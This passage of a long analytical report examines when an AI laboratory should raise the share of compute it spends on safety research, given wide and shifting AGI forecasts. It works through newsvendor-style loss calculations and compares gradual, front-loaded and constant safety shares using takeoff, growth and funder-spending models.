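The arrival date therefore varies by more than two and a half years because of uncertainty about the present. Better measurements of how much AI speeds up engineers could narrow this part of the range, and laboratories are in the best position to make them.

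The group's third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo finds it striking that all three methods gave him similar dates, and is slightly more confident as a result. But he guessed the inputs to all three. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if three separate teams had produced it.

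Other revisions came from changes in the forecasters' methods. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because the group had corrected its model, and to 2035 in November because of early results from a new model. The group has also changed what its forecasts assume. It had implied that they allowed for government action to slow AI down, but some members were assuming there would be none. All the members now assume there will be none. A laboratory should find out the reason for a revision before it changes its own date, because a new assumption about government policy can move a forecast without any new evidence about how fast AI is improving.

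The shift to a later Metaculus median for weakly general AI is harder to explain. METR's measurements were rising quickly at the time, so slower progress is an unlikely cause. Forecasters may have been learning about the question itself, which can stay open until a single system passes every test on its list.

### Can evidence narrow the range?

Ord argues that everyone should have a broad forecast because well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that equally capable people are wrong. Many of those people also have broad ranges, including Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events are already happening, when only the crudest responses will be left. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, he kept his median at 2038 but said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within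 nine months.

Sarma and colleagues emphasize how far the forecasts have moved. Surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power all point to earlier dates than they did a few years ago. Metaculus's median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues call this "timeline compression", meaning that the expected dates have come closer, not that the range has narrowed. They think experts will probably keep disagreeing until AGI either arrives or clearly fails to. The review therefore supports Ord on the width of the range.

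The researchers behind the review also treat the common direction as a stronger signal because it appears across methods they consider independent. The methods are less independent than they assume, because forecasters listen to each other. Kokotajlo, for example, chose a slower doubling time for coding uplift partly out of respect for Lifland's view. The review synthesizes existing forecasts. Language models wrote most of its text, which the researchers checked and revised.

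There is some evidence that the gap between medians has narrowed. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI were 31 years apart in 2021, 11 years apart in January 2024 and 3 years apart in April 2025. The gap has stopped narrowing since then, and was 4 years in January 2026. A reader of the newest update pointed out that the two medians were no closer even though Kokotajlo's was less than two and a half years away. One of the group's forecasters replied that this was somewhat concerning.

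New data can also make a forecast wider. When a reader asked whether another year of evidence would reduce the uncertainty about Automated Coder, a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog said that it should on average, but that the forecasters might become less confident if progress was slower than expected, because they would have to spread the probability over more years. A laboratory that waits for a narrower forecast is therefore most likely to get one when the capability is close and little time is left to prepare.

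Ord advises preparing for transformative AI to arrive early without betting everything on it. He suggests that some people specialize in work that produces results soon and others in work that takes five years or more. In his example, if there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before a book has had the five years it needs to have an effect, the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He also warns against giving a forecast as a single year, because people will dismiss the warning if that year passes without incident. A laboratory that announces a date for raising its safety share runs a similar risk unless it explains that the date is a precaution.

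A commenter on Ord's essay agrees that forecasts should be broad but thinks most people should still plan for early arrival. They give a 25 percent chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50 percent chance within five. They argue that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. This argument is more convincing for training reviewers and building tests than for detailed study of one model.

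Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners prepare for several scenarios and decide in advance what would make them reassess. They add that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. The 2026 revisions support this, since two forecasters moved their medians by 18 months in one quarter. A laboratory that needs 12 months to prepare and reviews its date once a year could lose all its preparation time between two reviews.

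## How much of a fixed date's value does uncertainty destroy?

If a laboratory knew when the capability would arrive, it could count back from that date by the time it needs to prepare, raise the share of its effort spent on safety on the resulting day, and lose nothing. Current forecasts are so wide and change so often that any date it sets will probably be too early or too late. A fixed date is still worth setting if it does better than raising the share today, which requires no forecast.

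The worked example can show when that is true. The mean arrival date is 36 months from now, preparation takes 12 months, and being ready a month too late does nine times as much harm as being ready a month too early. These inputs are invented, and the losses below are calculated from them, not taken from any study. The unit of loss is the "early month", the harm from being ready one month too early.

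### The loss that remains at the best date

Let q be the month in which the laboratory is ready, so that q = s + P. Its expected loss is

a × E[(T − q)⁺] + b × E[(q − T)⁺],

where E is the average over the forecast and the plus sign means that negative numbers count as zero. This is the usual cost function for the newsvendor problem, which Rossi, Prestwich and colleagues (2012), in *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem*, write in the same form for unsold stock and unmet demand. Expected earliness minus expected lateness is always μ − q, so the loss also equals

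a × (μ − q) + (a + b) × E[(q − T)⁺].

For a normal forecast, let z be the number of standard deviations between q and the mean, (q − μ)/σ. The expected lateness is then σ[φ(z) + zΦ(z)], where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the area to its left. The loss becomes

−aσz + (a + b)σ[φ(z) + zΦ(z)].

At the best date, the chance of being late equals the critical ratio, so Φ(z) = a/(a + b). The last term then contains aσz, which cancels the first term and leaves

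lowest expected loss = (a + b) × σ × φ(z).

In the example, the critical ratio is 10 percent, so z is −1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755. The lowest expected loss is therefore 1.755 early months for each month of standard deviation, or 15.8 early months if the standard deviation is 9 months. Doubling the standard deviation to 18 months doubles the loss to 31.6 early months.

About three quarters of this loss comes from being early, which the laboratory accepts to reduce the risk of being late. With a standard deviation of 9, it aims to be ready by month 24.5. Its expected earliness is then 12.0 months. Its expected lateness is only 0.43 months, but that adds as much loss as 3.8 months of earliness.

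The same formula gives the value of perfect information, which is the expected loss the laboratory would avoid by knowing the arrival date before choosing. It would lose nothing if it knew the date, so this value is the whole 15.8 early months. A company with Anthropic's accounts would lose up to an estimated $2 billion in revenue for each early month, so knowing the date would be worth up to $32 billion. Even cutting the standard deviation from 9 months to 8 would save 1.8 early months, or up to $3.5 billion, if the laboratory got the better forecast before choosing.

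These values are slightly too high, because a laboratory that learns of an arrival six months away still needs 12 months to prepare and will be late. Subtracting this unavoidable lateness leaves 15.7 early months at a standard deviation of 9 and 24.7 at a standard deviation of 18.

### Comparing the best date with starting now

If the laboratory starts now, it will be ready in month 12, on average 24 months before the capability arrives. The table compares starting now with the best date and with a date the laboratory finds by counting back from the median.

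| Standard deviation (months) | Best month for the rise | Loss at the best date | Loss from starting now | Loss from counting back from the median | Gain from the best date over starting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.2 | 5.3 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 18.7 |
| 6 | 16.3 | 10.5 | 24.0 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| 9 | 12.5 | 15.8 | 24.1 | 35.9 | 8.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 21.1 | 25.0 | 47.9 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 4.8 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 59.8 | 1.2 |
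| 18 | 0.9 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 71.8 | 0.04 |

With no uncertainty, the best date would be worth 24 early months more than starting now. A standard deviation of 9 months destroys about two thirds of that value, and one of 18 months destroys nearly all of it. Eighteen months is not extreme, since it puts just under four years between the 10th and 90th percentiles, whereas Kokotajlo's range is at least 23 years.

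Counting back from the median does worse than starting now once the standard deviation exceeds about six months. A laboratory that won't work out the critical ratio would therefore lose less by raising its share today than by using the median as a stand-in.

*The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) gives a formula for the difference in expected cost between any two choices, for a distribution of any shape. At a standard deviation of 9, waiting until month 12.5 saves 12.5 early months but adds 0.42 months to the expected lateness. Each added late month counts as ten early months, nine for the lateness itself and one because the laboratory had no unnecessary effort to save in that month. The gain is therefore 12.5 − 4.2, or 8.3. At a standard deviation of 18, the laboratory waits less than a month, and the added lateness cancels almost all of the saving.

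The result also depends on how much worse it is to be late.

| Cost of a month too late, relative to a month too early | Gain over starting now, standard deviation 9 | Gain over starting now, standard deviation 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 8.3 | 0.04 |
| 99 | 1.1 | 0 |

Leaders who consider the two errors about equally bad can still gain a lot from setting a date, even with the wider forecast. Those who fear a catastrophe have the strongest reason to schedule safety effort, but they gain little from a future date even with the narrower forecast. The best date moves up to today when the standard deviation reaches (μ − P) divided by the absolute value of z. That threshold is 18.7 months if the worse error is 9 times as bad as the other, but only 10.3 months if it is 99 times as bad.

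### Forecasts with other shapes

The wider normal forecast assigns a 2.3 percent chance to arrival before today. That chance accounts for more than half of the expected lateness from starting now (0.43 of 0.76 months), so the figure of 0.04 needs checking against a forecast that starts today.

A fixed date is somewhat more useful when the forecast is skewed. With a standard deviation of 9 months, the best date is worth 10.0 early months under a gamma distribution, compared with 8.3 under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 18 months, the best date under the gamma distribution is month 3.7. The laboratory loses 24.3 early months by starting then and 25.3 by starting now, so the date is worth only 1.1. The gain disappears when the standard deviation reaches about 22 months.

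A laboratory might not trust any particular shape. *Improved Semi-Parametric Bounds for Tail Probability and Expected Loss* (2024) includes a bound that uses only the mean and standard deviation. In the notation used here, the right choice keeps the expected loss at or below

σ × √(ab),

whatever the shape of the forecast. In the example, that is three early months for each month of standard deviation, or 27 at a standard deviation of 9. To guarantee it, the laboratory should start in month 12.0, close to the 12.5 that the normal curve gives.

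A forecast with a 10 percent chance of arrival in month 9 and a 90 percent chance of arrival in month 39 produces this worst case. Leaders might hold it if they believe that a training run already under way could produce the capability, and that otherwise they will have to wait for a new generation of chips. The mean is still 36 and the standard deviation still 9, but now every start from today to month 27 has the same expected loss of 27. Each month of waiting lowers the expected loss by 0.9 early months because the arrival may be late, and raises it by the same amount because the arrival may be early. A fixed date is then worth nothing, compared with 8.3 in the earlier case with the same standard deviation. A laboratory whose forecast is split between "very soon" and "much later" should look at the early part separately before it relies on any date.

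The laboratory also has to guess the standard deviation. A newsvendor can estimate demand from past sales, and Rossi and colleagues show how to use a few past observations to calculate a range of order quantities that contains the best one with a stated confidence. But a capability that has never existed has no past arrival dates to estimate from. Suppose the leaders assume a standard deviation of 9 and wait until month 12.5, but the true figure is 18. Their expected loss is 39.9 early months, 8.3 more than if they had started now. If they assume 18 and the true figure is 9, they start in month 0.9 and lose 23.2, which is 7.4 more than at the best date. The two errors add similar losses, but only the overconfident laboratory would have done better to start now than to set a date.

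### When arrival is equally likely every month

So far we have assumed that the laboratory keeps to its planned date even if the capability arrives first. A laboratory that noticed the arrival and raised its safety share at once would be ready P months too late, losing bP, however far away its planned date had been.

This changes the rule. Suppose that the capability hasn't arrived, and let h be the chance that it arrives within the next P months. If the laboratory starts now instead of a month later, it is ready a month sooner. That saves b if the capability arrives within those P months and costs a if it doesn't. The laboratory should therefore start when

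h = a/(a + b).

The laboratory now compares the same critical ratio with the chance of arrival during the next preparation period, given no arrival so far. In the normal example, this moves the best date from month 12.5 to 12.7 when the standard deviation is 9, and from month 0.9 to 4.1 when it is 18.

With a constant hazard, there is no best date in the future at all. If λ is the monthly hazard, the chance of arrival within the preparation time is

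h = 1 − e^(−λP),

and it is the same in every month. If it exceeds the critical ratio today, the laboratory should start today. If it is below the critical ratio today, it will still be below it next year and the year after, so the laboratory should wait until the capability arrives. With a preparation time of 12 months and a cost ratio of 9, the dividing line is a hazard of 0.88 percent a month, which means an average wait of nine and a half years.

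The table gives the expected loss, in early months, for one hazard on each side of that line.

| Monthly hazard | Chance of arrival within 12 months | Start now | Start in month 12 | Start in month 24 | Wait for arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21% | 51 | 63 | 73 | 108 |
| 0.5% | 6% | 192 | 187 | 182 | 108 |

In each row, the loss either only rises or only falls as the start date gets later. Any future date lies between starting now and waiting for arrival, so one of those two always has a lower loss.

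For the 0.5 percent hazard, the original rule, which ignores whether the capability has arrived, would instead set the rise for month 9.1, because the chance that the capability has already arrived reaches 10 percent by month 21.1. That makes sense if nobody can tell when the capability arrives. But a laboratory that can tell, and that repeats the calculation every month, will always find that the best date is another 9.1 months away, so it will never start.

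Setting a future date therefore makes sense only if the hazard rises over time. Whether it does depends on why the forecaster expects the capability. Someone who extrapolates a measured trend toward a threshold thinks arrival is unlikely until the trend gets close, so their hazard rises. Someone who thinks progress depends on an insight that could come at any time has a nearly constant hazard. A forecaster who gives weight to both views may have a hazard that rises and then falls, because each month that passes without the capability after the trend's expected date is evidence that extrapolating the trend was wrong.

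In the invented forecast from the end of 2026, preparation takes nine months. The chance of arrival within the next nine months rises to about 44 percent at the end of March 2028, falls to 32 percent by the end of that year, and doesn't return to 44 percent by the end of 2030. If preparation wasn't worth starting in March 2028, the passage of time alone won't make it worth starting in 2029.

This affects very broad forecasts most. Ord's forecast, for example, implies an average chance of about 6 percent a year between 2029 and 2038. A laboratory that needed 12 months to prepare and was sure to notice the arrival would start beforehand only if it considered being a month late at least about 15 times as bad as being a month early. The percentile rule gives a much earlier date for the same forecast because it assumes that the laboratory would keep waiting even after the capability had arrived.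 Leaders who take the danger of transformative AI seriously would probably put the ratio well above 15. They should then start before the arrival because being late would be so much worse than being early, rather than because of any particular year.

### What a wrong forecast costs

Small errors in the date add little to the expected loss. In the normal example with a standard deviation of 9, setting the date three months earlier than the best date raises the laboratory's expected loss by 0.8 early months, and setting it three months later raises the loss by 1.0. For an error of a year, the increases are 7.9 and 22. Forecasting work is therefore useful mainly when it corrects a large mistake.

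A 2022 model of a funder's spending on AI safety led to a similar conclusion. It found the best spending schedule for a short forecast, with a median of 2027, and for a medium one, with a median of 2039. It then calculated how well the funder would do by following the schedule for the wrong forecast. The measure of success was the probability that AGI goes well, with a discount for later dates.

In the main version, a funder who planned for the medium forecast when the short one was right scored 0.178, while the correct schedule scored 0.213, or 20 percent more. A funder who planned for the short forecast when the medium one was right scored 0.127, while the correct schedule scored 0.172, or 35 percent more. In a second version, which tracked the movement's overall capacity instead of its money, the correct schedule scored 18 percent more in the first case and 45 percent more in the second.

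The study's summary reports gains of 40 and 20 percent, and assigns the larger one to a funder who moves from medium to short timelines. In its worked figures and discussion, however, the larger gain goes to people who were wrongly confident that AGI would come soon. This is probably because a funder's savings grow, so a funder who spends too soon has less to spend later. A laboratory has a similar reason to wait, since the same share of its compute supports more research each year, but it can't save this year's unused chip time for next year.

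When the funder's confidence in the short forecast changed by less than 10 percentage points, the new schedule was hardly better than the old one. Even a change from 40 to 60 percent made very little difference. An unsure funder's best schedule already includes both early and late spending, so it works tolerably well under either forecast. A single date can't be spread out this way, so a laboratory that relies on one may suffer more from a wrong forecast than the funder does. These figures depend on guesses about how hard the problem is and how quickly extra spending loses its effect, and a more cautious model would probably give smaller gains.

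### Committing before anyone knows how safety research works

Gan measures a different kind of uncertainty, about how safety research works, by comparing 13 versions of it. In some versions, research is a quarter, half or one and a half times as productive as usual. In others, its early findings partly lose their value, or it also advances capability. The laboratory must commit to one constant split of compute that keeps customers' losses and the delay within fixed limits in every version.

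Gan judges each split by its regret, which is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than under the best split for the true version. The laboratory picks the split whose largest regret across the 13 versions is smallest. To find it, Gan searched 11,804 splits in steps of half a percentage point. Rossi and colleagues describe the same criterion in inventory research as a less conservative alternative to planning for the worst possible demand.

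| Does safety work also advance capability? | Regret in the main case | Regret across 12 changes to the model's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No | At most 0.28 points | At most 1.13 points |
| Yes | 4.8 to 8.4 points | 7.2 to 10.7 points |

The ranges in the main case cover several limits on customers' losses and several assumptions about how customers use compute after the takeoff period.

If safety work doesn't advance capability, the laboratory knows in advance how much lost service and delay each split will cause. How well the research works affects the danger that remains, but hardly changes which split is best within the laboratory's limits. For example, with the usual limit on lost service and customers able to use all the compute freed at the end, putting 14.5 percent into safety research is the best split on Gan's grid in all ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability.

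If safety work does advance capability, the same split causes less delay and less loss to customers than the laboratory planned for. A laboratory that knew this would use the difference to do more safety research. In the version that changes only this feature, the committed split leaves a 58.7 percent chance of catastrophe, 5.4 points more than the best split would.

A split can have low regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the main case, the same split leaves a 96.8 percent chance of catastrophe but has zero regret, because no other feasible constant split would have done better. The comparison also excludes splits that change during the takeoff period, so it measures only what a laboratory loses by committing to one constant share instead of another.

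More importantly for a fixed date, Gan assumes that everyone knows when the takeoff period begins and how long it lasts. One of his 12 changes shortens the period to nine months, but the laboratory knows this when it chooses. His small regrets are therefore evidence that a laboratory can commit to the size of its safety share without knowing much about safety research, but not that it can commit to a particular month.

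Getting the month wrong could easily increase the probability of catastrophe by more than any regret in the table. In the high-risk case, raising the share six months into the takeoff period instead of at its start adds 11 percentage points.

Leaders can also apply the regret criterion to the arrival date itself, which requires only an earliest and a latest plausible date, not probabilities. The laboratory minimizes its largest regret by aiming to be ready a fraction a/(a + b) of the way from the earliest date to the latest. If arrival could come at any time from month 18 to month 54, a laboratory with a cost ratio of 9 should be ready by month 21.6 and start in month 9.6. At worst, it would then lose 32.4 early months, compared with 42 if it started now. But each month added to the end of the range raises that worst loss by 0.9 early months, so a wide range still hurts the laboratory even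 if it assigns no probabilities.

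## Should the share rise in one step, rise gradually or stay constant?

If the share rises in one step on a fixed date, the whole increase depends on one guess about when advanced AI will arrive. A gradual rise spreads that risk over several dates, and a constant share requires no date.

### Giving each slice its own date

Suppose the laboratory raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of all compute in three equal slices of about 6.7 percentage points, all taken from customers. On Gan's square-root scale, customers left with i percent of compute instead of 45 lose a fraction 1 − √(i/45) of the value of their service. The first slice removes 7.7 percent of the original value, and the last removes 9.4 percent. The first slice also speeds up safety learning more, by 26 percent of its usual rate compared with 16 percent for the last.

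Being a month early therefore does less harm for the first slice than for any other, and being a month late does more. Each slice has its own critical ratio and best date. The table uses the earlier worked example, with a mean arrival in month 36 and 12 months of preparation. For the increase as a whole, being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early. The table divides the harm from being early among the slices according to how much service each one takes from customers, and the harm from being late according to how much learning each one adds.

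| Slice of the safety share | Cost of a month too late, relative to a month too early | Critical ratio | Best month, standard deviation 9 | Best month, standard deviation 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 11.7% | 12.7 | 7.3% | 10.9 | Now |
| 11.7 to 18.3% | 8.5 | 10.5% | 12.7 | 1.4 |
| 18.3 to 25% | 6.4 | 13.6% | 14.1 | 4.2 |

With the narrower forecast, the three dates are only about three months apart, and using them instead of the best single date lowers the expected loss by 1 percent. The slices would have to differ more for a gradual rise to be worth much. The first slice might go to building tests, while the last goes to more agents than people can supervise. If the cost ratios were 27, 9 and 3, the best dates would be months 7.8, 12.5 and 17.9. The expected loss would then be about 9 percent lower than with a single step, assuming that being a month late does the same harm for each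 slice.

If all the slices had the same cost ratio, they would all belong in the same month. Moving one three months earlier and another three months later would raise the expected loss by about 4 percent. Leaders who spread the increase out only because they are unsure of the arrival date accept a higher expected loss in exchange for a narrower range of outcomes.

A gradual rise has two practical advantages that these figures leave out. The leaders can still change the dates of later increases, which matters when forecasters move their medians by 18 months in a quarter. They can also use the time between increases to hire people to review the extra work.

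### The case for doing the most at the start

People who plan to raise the share in steps usually assume that safety effort should grow as the danger gets closer. Gan's results cast doubt on this assumption for the takeoff period. He compares different ways of using the same 11.5 percent of the period's services, which customers give up while capability research keeps its full share.

| Safety share during the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
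|---|---|
| 5% throughout (no service given up) | 75.0% |
| 5% until capability has covered 30% of its range, then 21.4% | 68.6% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% until capability has covered 30% of its range, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Best rule found with six stages | 51.1% |
| Best rule found with twelve stages | 51.0% |

The second row uses Gan's equations but is not one of his results. It describes a laboratory that waits and then spends the same service budget later. That laboratory achieves little more than a quarter of the risk reduction it would get by doing the extra work first.

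A single switch provides most of the benefit of good timing, and ten more stages add only 1.1 percentage points to it. The twelve-stage rule begins with more than a third of compute in safety research. It lowers the share at every stage until it reaches the 5 percent minimum halfway through the capability range, at about month 15 of 18. The exact switching point matters little. Switching at 20 or 40 percent of the range instead of 30 raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.6 points, provided the laboratory adjusts its shares to stay within the budget.

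Front-loading (doing more of the safety work at the start) also beats a constant share when the danger is smaller. If full speed carries a 10 percent risk, the constant share lowers it to 6.3 percent and the twelve-stage rule to 5.3 percent. But the advantage shrinks when customers can give up more. With a budget of 69.1 percent of the period's services, the constant share leaves a 31.2 percent risk and the twelve-stage rule 30.0 percent, probably because the laboratory can then maintain a large safety share throughout.

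Cuts to capability research should also come early. At a budget of 34.5 percent, if customers can use all the compute freed at the end, the best twelve-stage rule cuts capability research most at the start. It restores capability research to its full share once capability has covered 15 percent of its range, around month 8. An early cut gives safety research more time before the models reach each later capability level, and it mainly prolongs the levels at which they are not yet very dangerous.

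### Why safety comes before service, and what would reverse the order

At the best split, moving a little more compute from customers to safety would no longer be worth the service lost. In Gan's model, this makes the ratio of the safety share to the customer share proportional to

[(hazard still ahead × productivity of safety research) / value of a given customer share]².

The remaining hazard shrinks during the takeoff period, so new knowledge can protect against less of it. Meanwhile, a percentage point of compute becomes more valuable to customers because total compute grows and the models improve. Discounting future services has the opposite effect, but it is small at 3 percent a year. If safety research stays equally productive, the growth of compute, net of discounting, is alone enough to lower the ratio by more than 10 percent a month.

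The order reverses only if safety research becomes more productive fast enough:

g > λ/A + G/2 − r + q/2.

Here g is the monthly growth rate of safety productivity, λ is the current monthly hazard, A is the hazard still ahead, G is the growth rate of compute, r is the discount rate and q is the growth rate of model quality. If compute doubles every six months, G/2 − r is 5.5 percent a month, so g has to exceed that even if the other terms are close to zero. On Gan's full-speed path, the right-hand side is about 7 percent a month at the start and 14 percent in month 12. Safety research would have to be improving fast enough to double its productivity in less than ten months at the start, and in about five months by month 12.

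Nobody has measured g. Anthropic's index of the research that Claude leads can't replace that measurement, because it tracks how much of the work AI does rather than how fast safety knowledge accumulates. If productivity rises in step with capability, it has to reach at least 3.16 times its starting level over the takeoff period before the order can reverse at any point.

The condition is easier to meet if learning depends on the amount of safety compute instead of its share. When the part of learning that needs compute grows with the square root of total compute, extra chips help safety research as much as they help customers, and the G/2 term disappears. Later work is also more attractive if early knowledge loses its value as models change. If danger continues after the takeoff period, the ratio falls more slowly, but it still falls if productivity is constant and compute keeps growing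 this fast.

The formula applies to the safety share relative to the customer service share, not to the safety share alone, because the capability research share can change too. It holds only while neither share is at a limit, such as the 5 percent minimum for safety.

### Putting the switch on a calendar

Gan's two-stage rule switches at a level of capability, so the calendar date of the switch depends on how long the takeoff period lasts. For an 18-month takeoff period, his formulas place the switch at month 12.1, and a laboratory could plan a safety share of 25.8 percent for the first twelve months and 5 percent after that. Capability would reach the same level at month 5.5 if the takeoff period lasted nine months, and at month 27.4 if it lasted 36 months.

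The table compares the calendar version with the original rule and with a constant share. Its figures use Gan's method of refitting his scenario to each length so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk.

| Length of the takeoff period | Risk if the switch follows capability | Risk if the switch comes in month 12 | Risk with a constant 14.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 64% | 59% | 66% |
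| 18 months | 52% | 52% | 58% |
| 36 months | 29% | 52% | 41% |

In the nine-month case, the takeoff period ends before month 12, so the laboratory never lowers its safety share. The risk is lower than under the original rule, but customers lose 27 percent of the period's services instead of about 12 percent.

In the 36-month case, the laboratory returns to a 5 percent share when capability has covered only about 6 percent of its range. Customers lose just 3 percent of their services, but nearly all the danger is still to come, and the laboratory would have done better with a constant share.

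A fixed date for starting extra safety effort is too late if AI progress is fast, and a fixed date for ending it is too early if progress is slow. A laboratory that wants to front-load its safety work could set a calendar date for increasing effort but require evidence about AI capability before reducing it.

Even then, the results support a high starting share more strongly than a later reduction, because the reduction depends on assumptions that leaders may not want to rely on. Gan's main case assumes that safety knowledge keeps its full value as models improve and that the danger ends with the takeoff period. A laboratory that cut its safety share to 5 percent and then found that its early methods had stopped working would have little time to recover.

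### Growth models with a rising share

Economists who study long-run growth have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) considers an economy in which some technologies save lives and others threaten them. Under standard assumptions about preferences, the value of life may rise faster than consumption. If it does, society gives safety priority over growth, and the best growth rate may be well below the feasible one.

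This is because extra consumption is worth less to people who already have a lot. Someone whose income doubles gains less from the next dollar than before, but has as much reason to want another year of life, so they will pay more for it. A shorter article, *Life and growth*, connects this to health spending, which has risen as a share of the economy in every OECD country with data for the period the article covers.

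*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020) applies similar reasoning to the survival of civilization. In its model, the risk first rises as technology advances, then falls once people are rich enough to spend heavily on safety. A revised version (Aschenbrenner and Trammell 2024) argues that faster progress typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because society spends less time at each level of technology and becomes willing to give up more consumption for safety. The latest version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) finds that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may be high, because stopping growth is also dangerous when a risky technology already exists.

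Gan attributes the difference to how he models services, danger and learning. His service budget weights every unit of service equally at every date, even though customers receive far more of it later. If extra service lost value as fast as consumption does in the growth models, the growth of compute would no longer make a customer's share more valuable. With a logarithmic scale, for example, doubling total compute adds the same value whatever share customers receive, so the growth of compute and model quality would no longer appear in the timing formula.

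Changing how services are valued does not necessarily reverse the order, because the danger in Gan's main case still ends with the takeoff period, so safety knowledge has less left to protect in month 15 than in month 3. In the growth models, by contrast, society continues to face danger and has a long future to protect. Gan's assumption that learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount also favors early work.

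The two results may fit together because they apply to different periods. While a laboratory is years away from Automated Coder, its resources are growing and most of the danger is still ahead, so the growth models' reason for raising the safety share applies. Once the takeoff period begins, the remaining hazard shrinks within months, and Gan's reasons for front-loading apply. If so, the share would rise before takeoff, peak near its beginning and fall later. No single model covers the whole path, so this is only a plausible combination.

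Growing richer does not guarantee that anyone will spend more on safety. In a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter endorses Carl Shulman's objection that the paper treats existential risk policy as a single collective decision to maximize everyone's welfare. A company that chooses its own safety share has to consider its competitors and doesn't bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

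### A funder's spending schedule

Charitable funders face a similar choice with money instead of compute. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety and wants to maximize the chance that AGI goes well. The funder can buy research or influence, and unspent money earns a return. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is how much control the funder has over how others develop AGI.

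Both purchases have strongly diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling spending on influence produces 1.15 times as much. Influence also fades quickly, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, while research loses about 3 percent of its value a year. The two stocks together determine how prepared the funder is, and the probability of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness increases. If p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t and Q(t) is the chance of success if it does, the funder maximizes

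∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt,

where d is a discount rate, set at 2 percent a year, for other disasters that would make the work useless.

Cook and Corlouer conclude that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimate that funders spent at most 3 percent in 2022. The 35 percent rate applies when the median arrival date is 2030 and safety is hard. With a median of 2040 and medium difficulty, the best schedule averages about 12 percent a year until 2030. Compared with spending 4 percent of capital every year, the best schedule raises the chance of success by 39 percent in the most favorable case and by less than 2 percent in the least favorable.

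In an earlier, simpler model of the same choice, the best spending rate never exceeds 5 percent a year, even when the median arrival of AGI is only a decade away. The funder in that model also values the money left over after AGI arrives. In both models, the best rate is higher when AGI is likely to arrive sooner, but the rates differ considerably.

A late warning could change the schedule. Cook and Corlouer's main results assume no warning, but they also consider a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows when AGI will arrive and can spend some of the remaining money at once. A six-month warning in which the funder can spend 10 percent of its money raises the chance of success by 36 percent, and a one-year warning in which it can spend 20 percent raises it by 56 percent. Unexpectedly, the best spending rate before the warning is higher than it would be without one. These figures are unreliable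 because a reader found that the value of late spending depended on the unit of money used in the calculation.

Most of the inputs are also weak. The model has about 40 adjustable parameters, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, "sometimes no more". In a follow-up, he drew nearly all the parameters at random from ranges and looked for simple spending rules that did well across them. The best fixed rate was 4 to 6 percent of capital a year. When the rate could change once, in 2030, the best rule was about 8 percent before then and about 6 percent afterward. The follow-up used few samples, but it suggests that a funder who is unsure of nearly all these parameters should spend at a nearly constant rate, slightly higher at the start.

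In a second version of the model, the funder builds up general capacity, such as skills, people and trust, and then uses it up on work that helps immediately but quickly loses its value. Spending is heaviest after the most likely arrival date. One reader found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model.

The criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the most likely date in these forecasts is very early. Cook and Corlouer use a log-normal curve, which rises quickly and has a long tail of late dates. With a median of 2040 and a 75 percent chance of arrival by 2060, the curve peaks around 2027, and only about 13 percent of the probability falls before then. Waiting past the peak can make sense if capacity is growing by 20 to 40 percent a year.

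A laboratory has less reason to wait than a funder because it can't store unused compute. Its own capability research also changes the arrival date. In the funder model, by contrast, the arrival date doesn't depend on anything the funder does, and research and capability are independent of each other.

### The case for a constant share

A laboratory that keeps its safety share constant still increases its safety effort if AI labor is growing fast. In Gan's scenario, with the share held at 5 percent, eightfold growth in compute and better models would make safety research about 28 times as fast by the end of the takeoff period. This assumes that safety research benefits from both as much as capability research does. Raising the share fivefold would multiply the speed by only another 2.2.

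But capability research also becomes 28 times as fast. A laboratory with a constant share would therefore do about as much safety work per step in capability as it did at the beginning. That is enough only if a much more capable model takes no more work to make safe than an earlier one.

In Gan's alternative version, where learning speeds up as total compute grows, a constant 5 percent share leaves a 59 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the main case. That reduction is almost as large as the one the laboratory gets in the main case by tripling its share. Raising the share to 14.5 percent in the alternative version lowers the risk by another 24 percentage points, to 35 percent, compared with a 17-point reduction in the main case. Fast-growing AI labor therefore doesn't weaken the case for a higher share.

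The writer Michael Dickens doubts that companies will use their AI labor for safety when it matters. He points out that AI companies already assign most of their human employees to capability research. He expects them to use human-level AI systems the same way, in which case capability would probably outpace safety. A leading company could always cite a rival a few months behind as a reason to keep advancing, until its models were dangerous enough to kill everyone.

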